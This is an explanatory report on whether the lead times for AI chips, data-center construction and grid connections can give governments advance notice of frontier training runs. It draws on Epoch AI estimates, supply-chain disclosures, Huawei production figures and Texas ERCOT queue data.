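# Construction and supply lead times for AI chips and data centers as early warning for governments

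## What counts as advance notice, and how the argument runs

To train one of the largest AI models, a company needs tens of thousands of chips, buildings to hold them and electricity to run them. Chip orders, grid connections and construction take months to years, and much of the work is publicly visible. A government that could interpret these preparations might learn of a powerful new model before training began. Whether this is possible depends on how long the preparations take, how early an outsider can recognise them, and what the outsider knows at that point.

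### What a training run needs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, computers pass enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers. Researchers measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that this number has risen about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. The largest run of known size in its July 2026 summary is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish these figures, so there may well have been larger runs.

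A short calculation shows why that much computation requires so many chips. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that many developers bought in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second in training, and a run might achieve 30% of that in practice. Both are round figures that Epoch AI uses. At that rate, one H100 would need about 53,000 years to train Grok 4. Training would take a little over six months with 100,000 H100s, which is roughly the number that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives for Grok 4.

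A developer also can't make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones will overtake a run that takes too long. Epoch AI estimated that the longest training run worth doing is about nine months, with a range of roughly six to fourteen.

The chips also have to exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-center rack, according to Epoch AI. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so liquid has to. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat, and satellites can photograph this equipment.

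Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1.979 x 10^15 operations a second. This specification-sheet figure is about twice the working rate in the calculation above, even before accounting for idle time. Analysts measure electrical capacity either as IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or as facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads and is typically about 1.3 times as large. For example, Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and about 255,000 H100e with two buildings running.

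### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the case for advance notice is this:

1. The largest training runs need very large amounts of hardware.
2. Putting that hardware in place takes years.
3. Outsiders can see the preparations.
4. So governments can know about the largest runs in advance.

The first premise is sound for the largest runs but weak for everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. With computation growing fivefold a year, the biggest run still needs around three times as much power each year, if runs do not get longer. But a run of fixed size needs over a third less power every year. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) adds that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for any given ability,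 and that some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations. Hardware can therefore give advance notice only of abilities at the frontier. A dangerous ability that needed a giant site one year may need only a modest one a few years later.

An AI developer's statements support the second premise. In July 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expected frontier training to need data centers of 5 gigawatts (GW) in 2028, and complained of "yearslong delays" from permits, transmission approvals and grid connections in the United States. Anthropic was proposing ways to speed up construction, so it had reason to stress the delays. Independent measurements of build times, covered in a later section, vary widely. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from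 the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the 1-year figure was a company's own projection.

The best-known academic defence of the third premise is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which named detectability as one of four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. (The others are that owners can deny access to chips, that anyone can count them, and that very few firms make them.) They argued that an AI supercomputer was detectable because it had tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts and sat in an industrial building the size of several football fields. Such a building cost up to several billion dollars and had to go through a complex process of permits and power allocation. Their example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, would draw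 more than 25 MW before networking, storage and cooling. Abilene has since reached 824 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's data, over thirty times as much, which strengthens their case for detectability.

The paper claimed much less about timing. Sastry and colleagues observed that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large chip orders, but they offered this as a sign of scarcity. They also thought that data on computing power could help officials forecast which developers would matter, and what AI might be able to do, in the coming years. But in arguing for detectability, they gave no figure for the time between the first visible sign of a site and the first run in it. They also warned that finding a data center does not identify the models on it, which would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines. This warning counts against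 the conclusion in step 4. When Heim and colleagues restated the case six weeks later, they wrote that advanced chips "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously" and that watching large-scale cloud use would allow a faster regulatory response. That response would be to activity already under way, so it falls well short of advance notice.

Other researchers doubt that AI data centers are easy to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because a developer could spread a training run over many existing sites to hide it. The paper counts around 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw steady loads, so the utility can't identify an AI site from the size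 of its load alone.

These objections are strongest for small sites and for developers who are trying to cheat. The number of data centers falls quickly with size, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 above 100 MW in 2023. A new gigawatt campus with rows of chillers beside it is hard to mistake for a paper mill, and the companies that build such campuses mostly announce them anyway. The third premise therefore holds for giant new sites, but not for every way of assembling the same number of chips.

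### Notice of capacity, of a site and of a run

Step 4 is about knowing of a training run, but everything before it is about hardware. A government might have three kinds of notice. *Notice of capacity* means knowing how much computing power will exist. *Notice of a site* means knowing where that computing power will be and whose it will be. *Notice of a run* means knowing which model a developer will train, and when.

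Capacity is the easiest to learn and the least specific. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips was running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. An official who knew the total exactly would still know little about who could train which models.

Knowing a data center's location narrows down who might be using it, but often identifies only the company that rents out the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location does not settle who uses it, since customers rent many of them remotely. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In its database of 96 large AI data centers, Epoch AI names the owner of the chips at 86 sites and the user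 at 71, and it grades some of those names as only likely or speculative.

Even if the user is also known, it remains uncertain whether the site will be used for a training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But the site might do no training, because most AI computing power is used to answer users' requests with finished models. Nobody can tell which from the cables outside, because the traffic typical of training passes between chips on the site's internal network, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out.

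A training run that uses a new data center could start before the site opens. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run, so a company could begin on machines it already has and bring in the new site later. There are also more and more runs to tell apart. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP, one of the thresholds that lawmakers use, to February 2025, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

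Notice of capacity and notice of a site, even together, are not notice of a training run. To learn of a run, a government also needs information from inside the company or from the company that rents it the chips.

### From lead time to usable notice

For capacity and sites, at least, the amount of notice is a matter of subtraction. The lead time runs from the decision to obtain something until the thing is usable. The detection delay is the part of it that passes before an outside observer could recognise the project. What is left is the warning time, and a government also needs time to act:

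warning time = lead time − detection delay

usable notice = warning time − response time

Usable notice can be negative, meaning that the government knew beforehand but could not act in time. It also varies by measure, since a request for information takes less time than a new law.

The lead time of a data center is not the sum of its parts. A developer orders chips, applies for power and pours concrete during the same months. The site then needs fit-out, the installation of cooling, power equipment, servers and networks. At any moment the remaining wait is roughly

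remaining wait = the longest of (chips, power, building) + fit-out

where each term in the brackets is the time that path still needs. A path that is already complete counts as zero, and finishing it early brings the opening no closer unless it was the longest one.

A hypothetical company decides today to build a data center. Its chips will arrive in 10 months, the building will be ready in 14 and the grid connection in 20, and fit-out will then take 4 more. The site opens after 24 months, although the stages add up to 48, because the first three run in parallel. An observer identifies the project from a permit in month 6, and the government needs 12 months to carry out its planned measure. The table shows what happens if the company finds faster ways to get power and a building, with the detection delay and response time held fixed.

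| Invented case (all figures in months) | Chips | Power | Building | Fit-out | Lead time | Warning time | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, new building | 10 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| On-site gas plant, new building | 10 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| On-site gas plant, existing building | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 | −2 |

The gas plant saves 8 months on power but only 6 on the opening, because the building then takes longest to finish. Buying the chips a year earlier would not have changed any of the lead times. From the top row to the bottom row, the lead time falls by a third and the warning time by almost half, because the lost months come out of the time the observer could have used.

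Industry sources describe the same pattern. Moody's, in *Power without delivery*, tells lenders that a completed AI data center may still be waiting for electricity. Mondaq's *Critical Path To First Token* describes teams that build schedules around a power date that nobody has checked against the grid operator's queue or equipment delivery times. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, worries about the opposite mismatch, in which AI companies end up "with too many chips and not enough operable server farms." A stock of delivered chips is therefore poor evidence that a site will open soon.

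The rule simplifies, because large campuses open building by building and so have several opening dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of an even larger Fairwater site would start running in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027, eighteen months later. The date that matters is when enough of the site is running for the use a government cares about.

### Lead times by size of investment

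The length of the longest path depends on how much the developer wants to build. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated lead times for rising levels of spending and identified the main obstacle at each level.

| Main constraint | Investment in computing power | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
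| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrade of a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| New leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Later, the same article gives 8 months, with 4 months as a plausible lower value. The rows fit the one-year figure better, because from buying chips to building a fab, spending rises by a little over three factors of ten and the lead time by about four years.

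These lead times are estimates from examples, often only one or two per row of the table. The half-year for buying chips is based on a 10,000-chip expansion by Meta that took six months and on analysts' reports of delivery times. Data centers typically took one to two years, but xAI finished Colossus in Memphis in 122 days, an exception the article itself cites. The 4–5 years for a fab combine about three years of construction with an allowance for permits and other preliminaries. Epoch AI also defines lead time more broadly than the formulas above, as the time from planning a new model to deploying it, and acknowledges in a note that the starting point for fabs is "fairly vague".

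The two ends of the table are the most useful. A new fab is visible years ahead, but its chips will go to many buyers for many purposes, so it gives notice only of capacity. Renting is the step closest to a training run, and its lead time is close to zero. In Epoch AI's example, Google Cloud takes reservations between six hours and three days ahead. The sums in that row are small by frontier standards, but they pay for training runs of around 10^24 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the run that produced DeepSeek-V3, a prominent Chinese model.

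## Chip supply: from factory construction to delivered servers

An AI chip passes through several factories before it reaches a data center. Some steps take weeks and others take years, and the slow ones determine how early an outsider could know that more chips are coming. The steps are easiest to follow backwards from the server rack.

### From the rack back to the wafer

Manufacturers assemble racks from chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and the buyer then connects and tests them. Nvidia's largest cloud customers put its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Assembly can still delay a new product. In a study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI (2026) notes that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip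 Blackwell racks, and that denser racks for its future Rubin Ultra chips have reportedly slipped to 2028.

Advanced packaging comes before assembly. A factory mounts the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, next to stacks of memory on a thin base full of copper wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, calls its version CoWoS, and nearly every major AI chip uses it. Packaging was the main obstacle to AI chip production in 2023. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis considered it "tight but easing". But analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million AI chips to three million, reportedly for lack of CoWoS capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia was still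 paying to expand packaging, including agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor.

The memory beside the logic dies is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked ordinary memory dies. HBM requires three to four times as many wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut dies) per gigabyte as standard memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market. All three have seen earlier booms end in bankruptcies, and memory makers cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money.

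Turning wafers into finished chips takes months. In its model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished AI chip. This figure is for Chinese factories and is not a measured average for Nvidia's suppliers. But if Nvidia's chips take about as long, a wafer that enters a factory today could be in a working server in a little over half a year. The long waits arise because factories have no spare capacity to start more wafers.

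In May 2026, CNAS identified logic wafers and memory as the two tightest limits on chip supply. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run at around 100% or higher, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Later evidence suggests that memory has become at least as scarce as wafers. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the company's finance chief described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" that had exceeded Nvidia's expectations. Wafers were still short in October, when Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reported that TSMC's management said demand for AI chips far exceeded supply.

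The companies disagree about when the shortage will end. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Nvidia expects limited supply to hold it back until at least the end of January 2028, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

### Why new capacity takes years

The fastest way to add capacity is to put more machines into an existing fab. Epoch AI estimates that this takes two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for the equipment, much of it from the Dutch company ASML. Engineers then have to install the machines and adjust the process until most of the chips on each wafer work.

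A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a new fab also needs clean rooms, which take years to construct. American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years on average, according to Epoch AI, and permits can add years more. Federal environmental reviews averaged around four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

TSMC's site in Arizona fits Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new fab. The company announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. It announced the second in December 2022. According to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's earnings call, the building was complete by October 2026, workers were installing equipment, and TSMC had brought the start of volume production forward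 to the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, the second fab would also take a little over four and a half years, with most of the last year coming after the building was complete. CNAS reports that customers had already booked the whole output of the fourth Arizona fab, although construction had not begun.

However, outsiders can get much less than four years' notice of a fab. At the same October meeting, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Unless TSMC can build far faster in Taiwan than in Arizona, it must have decided on the fab, or started preparing for it, well before the announcement. The warning time for a fab can therefore be less than half its lead time.

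TSMC is also trying to construct and equip around 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Most of the chips from these fabs will arrive too late to relieve the present shortage.

### What outsiders can see, and when

Most of the companies in this chain are publicly traded, so they have to tell investors a good deal about their plans. The table shows roughly how early each kind of information appears and whether it identifies the buyer of the chips.

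| Trace | When it appears | Is the buyer identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory makers' capital spending | Two years or more before the additional chips | No |
| New fabs and statements about booked capacity | One to four years before production | Seldom |
| Memory makers' long-term contracts | Up to several years before delivery | Usually only the chip designer |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | From months to over three years before delivery | No, only the suppliers |
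| Announcements of very large chip orders | Up to two years before the last delivery | Yes, occasionally with the site |
| Cloud companies' spending plans | About a year before the money is spent | Yes, but not the number of chips |
| Customs data | After the goods cross a border | Only the country |

Capital spending is the earliest of these. CNAS found that TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, while spending on AI chips was rising steeply. Comparing the two trends in 2024 would have given about two years' warning of the 2026 shortage. TSMC has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026 and will spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In October, TSMC declined to give a figure for 2027. 张 quotes forecasts from $75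 billion, the average among analysts, to $90 billion, so outside forecasts differed by a fifth within three months of the start of that spending. TSMC's budget also covers phone chips and its other products.

Nvidia's supply commitments, its contractual obligations to buy components and manufacturing capacity, concern AI more directly. Nvidia discloses the total every quarter, and it rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in late October. According to Tom's Hardware, $69 billion of the latest total is scheduled by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following year, $92 billion in the year after that, and $26 billion later still. Nvidia has also named many of the suppliers, including TSMC and all three large memory makers. The totals don't show which cloud company will receive the chips. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to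 multiyear memory purchases, and because memory prices are rising so fast, part of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

Long-term memory contracts also lock up production capacity, and CNAS points out that other buyers may then be unable to get more at any price. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for additional capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google. A developer without a reservation can therefore wait much longer for the same chip than a developer with one. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that buying chips takes half a year is a poor guide for a company that has nothing reserved.

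Cloud companies publish spending plans under their own names. Early in 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year. In August, Nvidia put the expected total for the top five at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. These sums pay for land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean proportionately more chips.

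Orders can also overstate demand. During the chip shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough chips, and manufacturers that expanded in response later had idle factories. TSMC's chief executive has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real. An observer adding up orders would face the same uncertainty without his access to customers.

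Customs data are the slowest source. Governments publish monthly totals by product category and country. These totals can confirm that a country has imported more servers, but by then the servers may be only weeks from use. They do not include the names of the importing companies.

### From revenue to a count of the world's chips

Analysts can combine these sources to estimate how much AI computing power exists. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a database of chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The chips sold totaled more than 15 million H100 equivalents and would need more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Companies often don't disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI worked from financial reports and other analysts' estimates.

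In outline, the arithmetic for each type of chip is

computing power sold (H100e) = (revenue from the chip ÷ its price) × (its peak performance ÷ that of an H100)

and the analyst adds up the results. The difficulty is in the first bracket. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter that ended in late October 2026. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300, a leading Nvidia chip, at roughly $40,000. Dividing one by the other gives 2.7 million chips for the quarter, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2026 is 5.9 million, or about 1.5 million a quarter. Sales grew during the year, which explains some of the gap. But the revenue also includes networking equipment, separately sold processors and newer systems at other prices, and anyone who ignores these will count far too many chips. The analyst has to divide the revenue among products that the company doesn't report separately.

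Epoch AI also estimates Nvidia's chip supply from memory production. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers the world's factories devote to HBM, assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the output in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028, and calculates how many chips that memory could supply. The uncertain quantity in this method is Nvidia's share of HBM, not its prices. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100e, since a typical one is equivalent to nearly four H100s.

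The resulting total counts chips that companies have sold. Some may be in warehouses or waiting for electricity, and others have worn out. Epoch AI's estimates of the total also vary by date and publication, partly because the total grows so quickly. They have included 15 million, 16 million and, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, 20 million H100e.

### The supply ceiling

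A count of existing chips becomes advance notice when an analyst adds what the factories can make next. No data center can use chips that nobody has manufactured, so

future world capacity ≤ chips made so far + chips that factories can make by then

According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will produce more AI computing capacity in 2026 than the total in operation at the end of 2025. By 2028, Nvidia could be making almost 100 million H100 equivalents a year.

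The ceiling is less certain for later years. Chips for the coming year must come almost entirely from existing production lines. Supply two years ahead also depends on equipment that manufacturers are ordering now, and supply three years ahead depends on fabs under construction, such as the one in Tainan. After that, companies have time to build fabs they haven't yet announced, so the ceiling is no longer very informative.

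Nvidia's forecasts give an idea of how well outsiders can estimate chip supply a year ahead. In August 2026, customers' plans pointed to 100% growth in demand, measured in revenue, but Nvidia expected its supply to allow only about 70% more revenue in the next fiscal year. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that projections before the announcement had been for 44% growth, which put revenue about 15% below what Nvidia thought it could supply. Three months later, Nvidia raised its forecast to 75%, citing stronger demand and additional manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure.

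Manufacturers can also get more AI chips out of the same factories. AI companies used to obtain wafers by outbidding phone makers, but CNAS expects this to add less supply now that AI takes so much of the most advanced capacity. Chip designers can do more, for example by using less memory per chip. Nvidia originally planned a terabyte of memory for each Rubin Ultra chip but is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes. At that level, the same memory supply would be enough for about five times as many chips, provided there were enough logic wafers. Limits on memory or wafer supply therefore only loosely limit computing power.

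### From world supply to a particular site

To trace chips from world supply to a site, an observer has to find out who is buying them. Sellers sometimes announce this. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy two million more Nvidia chips between that quarter and the middle of 2028. The announcement gave almost two years' notice of the purchase but no locations, and AWS can spread the chips over many data centers and rent them to many customers.

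Some disclosures are much more specific. Nvidia has guaranteed leases on nine buildings at a campus in Ohio, with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, which OpenAI will rent for 20 years. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service, and that Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029. Nvidia puts the campus's capacity at around 1.5 million chips per generation of hardware. So in the second half of 2026 anyone could learn the site, the user, the approximate size and a range of opening dates, about 18 to 29 months ahead. This information is public because the guarantees expose Nvidia to a financial risk of up to $105 billion. A company that paid for its own campus would have no such guarantee to disclose.

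The destination of chips can also change late. In March 2026 regulatory uncertainty stalled Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China, so Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders. CNAS uses the episode to argue that chips for China and chips for the United States compete for the same factories. An observer who had assigned that capacity to Chinese buyers would have been wrong about both the country and the type of chip. Even finished hardware can go to a different customer. Nvidia reassures its investors that if an AI developer cannot pay, others can use the machines.

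A company with stockpiled chips doesn't have to wait for a factory to make them, and no new order will appear in anyone's accounts before its data center opens. Stockpiled components, which Huawei has used, also shorten the wait, but packaging and assembly still take months.

### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI used the supply of memory to estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Half of the 2026 chips would use ordinary memory with lower bandwidth. Another 430,000 would use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect or that was smuggled in 2025. Only 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining 80,000 would use memory smuggled in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* separately reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

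Each of these numbers depends on further estimates. For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, devotes to it, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output at first and 65% later, and allows for defects and the five-month delay. To estimate smuggling, it counts any above-normal revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as illegal sales and divides that by a price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls this part "highly speculative".

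Despite this uncertainty, the 1.5 million chips are clearly a small share of what Nvidia will ship. They amount to about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and even the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates raise the share only to 6%. Officials can rely on this result to compare national capacity, but it is much less useful for detecting a large Chinese site. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, the 430,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory would provide about 330,000 H100e, more than OpenAI's Abilene site had with two buildings running. Nobody could have inferred those chips from the output of Chinese memory factories.

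Chinese developers also use chips that Huawei didn't make. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese companies' own chips make up around 900,000 of this, including about 700,000 from Huawei. Legal imports account for some 460,000 and smuggled chips for about as many, though the range for smuggling is from under 200,000 to over 1.3 million. The largest part, roughly a million, is in machines abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Such estimates are fragile. ChinaTalk raised its median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single news story about an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models would need for training and use, gave nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk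 is still confident only in the order of magnitude.

The forecast for 2028 depends on the same unknowns. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around one million H100e that year with Chinese HBM alone. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the figure would be about 11 million. The ceiling for Huawei could be wrong by a large factor if enough foreign memory gets through, whereas errors for Nvidia are measured in percentages because forecasters can work from audited accounts and a handful of suppliers.

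## Electric power: grid queues, equipment and on-site plants

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site alone will need about as much power as Seattle. A developer that wants this much power from the grid has to apply well before the site is ready. The application includes the site's location, its size and the date the developer hopes to start drawing power. This is most of what an outside observer would like to know, but few outsiders see these applications.

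### From application to switch-on

Texas has the country's fastest-growing data-center market, according to KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, details its procedure for connecting "large loads" in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The procedure covers all sites with a peak demand of at least 75 MW. At Abilene's ratio of chips to facility power, 75 MW would run about 66,000 H100e, fewer than the roughly 100,000 H100s that trained Grok 4. A new site big enough for a frontier training run therefore has to go through this procedure to draw power from the Texas grid.

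The developer first applies to the local transmission utility, which owns the high-voltage lines in the area. The developer pays a fee and submits a load commissioning plan, a schedule of how much power the site will draw at each stage. The utility passes the request to ERCOT, which gives the project a number.

The utility's engineers then do a load study, simulating the grid with the new site attached to check whether it would stay stable, including after a fault. ERCOT has ten business days to comment on the draft and can extend that period by twenty. It has another ten business days to decide on the final version. If the site needs new lines or substations, the utility moves the dates in the commissioning plan to fit.

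A finished grid connection study can quickly go out of date. Many developers ask for a gigawatt or more, and one new project of that size can change the results for every project nearby. Jeff Billo of ERCOT, quoted in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026), called the repeated restudies a "study doom loop".

Once ERCOT approves the study, the developer has 180 days to sign an agreement, put up financial security and tell the utility to start building, or ERCOT can cancel the project. The utility generally begins work on the substation and lines only after the developer has done all three. Before the site can draw power, ERCOT must also add it to its grid model, check its measuring equipment and assess how its computers respond to voltage dips. Data centers tend to disconnect during these dips, and losing several at once could destabilize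 the grid.

| Step | Who has the documents | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Application and commissioning plan | Developer, utility, ERCOT | State totals |
| Load study | Utility, ERCOT, neighboring utilities | State totals by stage |
| Agreement and security | Developer and utility, with confirmation to ERCOT | State totals, plus anything the developer tells investors |
| Substation and line work | Developer, utility, contractors | The work itself, and ERCOT's plans for grid upgrades |
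| Energization (switch-on) | Developer, utility, ERCOT | Total power in use, plus company announcements |

ERCOT publishes the totals every month, but Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, keeps the names behind them confidential. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law exempts any information a utility gives ERCOT about a project from the state's public-records act. So a state official with the right authority could learn of a site soon after the developer applies, while everyone else has to wait for the developer to announce it or for other evidence to appear.

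Developers announce progress toward a grid connection when they want to impress investors. IREN, a data-center company, disclosed that its 2 GW Sweetwater campus had conditionally passed ERCOT's first screening, according to Asianet Newsable's *IREN Is Building Out Its AI Power Footprint*. IREN had energized a substation there earlier in 2026 and was building 300 MW of data center capacity, due in the last quarter of 2027. The power connection was ready at least a year before the computers, and only 15% of the planned capacity was under construction. IREN said ERCOT had also included more of its projects, but it won't announce those sites until it has signed their grid agreements.

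### Power plants wait in a different queue

"Interconnection queue" often refers to the list of power plants and batteries waiting to supply the grid. Data centers are in a separate queue for large consumers, or "large loads". In Texas the two queues are easy to confuse because they are about the same size. ERCOT (2026) counted 454 GW of plants and batteries at the end of February 2026 and about 410 GW of large loads a month later. Solar farms and batteries made up three-quarters of the supply queue, and gas plants 13%.

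Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants and storage projects built between 2018 and 2024 took a median of more than four years from request to operation. This widely quoted figure does not measure how long data centers wait. Engineers study different problems when connecting a data center, because the grid must bring electricity to it rather than carry electricity away.

One campus can also appear in both queues. If a developer connects a data center and its own gas plant to the Texas grid, the data center goes through the large-load procedure and the plant goes through the generator procedure. Anyone who adds the two queues to estimate the size of the building boom will count that campus twice.

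### Why the queue is much larger than the construction

At the end of 2024, large consumers had asked ERCOT for 63 GW. By November 2025 the figure was 226 GW, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It had reached an estimated 474 GW by August 2026, when the Texas governor paused approvals to allow for an audit (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). Data centers account for roughly 90% of that total.

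The requests in the Texas queue can't all be real. The state's electricity demand peaked at 85.5 GW in August 2023, less than a fifth of the queue. Epoch AI expects all the AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Data centers in the Texas queue have requested at least fourteen times as much, although some of those requests are for the early 2030s.

ERCOT's report for April 2026, summarized in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, shows how far the projects had progressed.

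| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Study under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Agreements signed, security paid, connection work authorized | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on but not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 22 GW in the third row is the queue's closest measure of construction, and it is only a twentieth of the total. But it counts commitments to build grid connections, which can be far larger than the data centers being built beside them, as at Sweetwater. Power in use rose from 5.3 GW in November 2025 to 5.9 GW in the April report, while the queue almost doubled.

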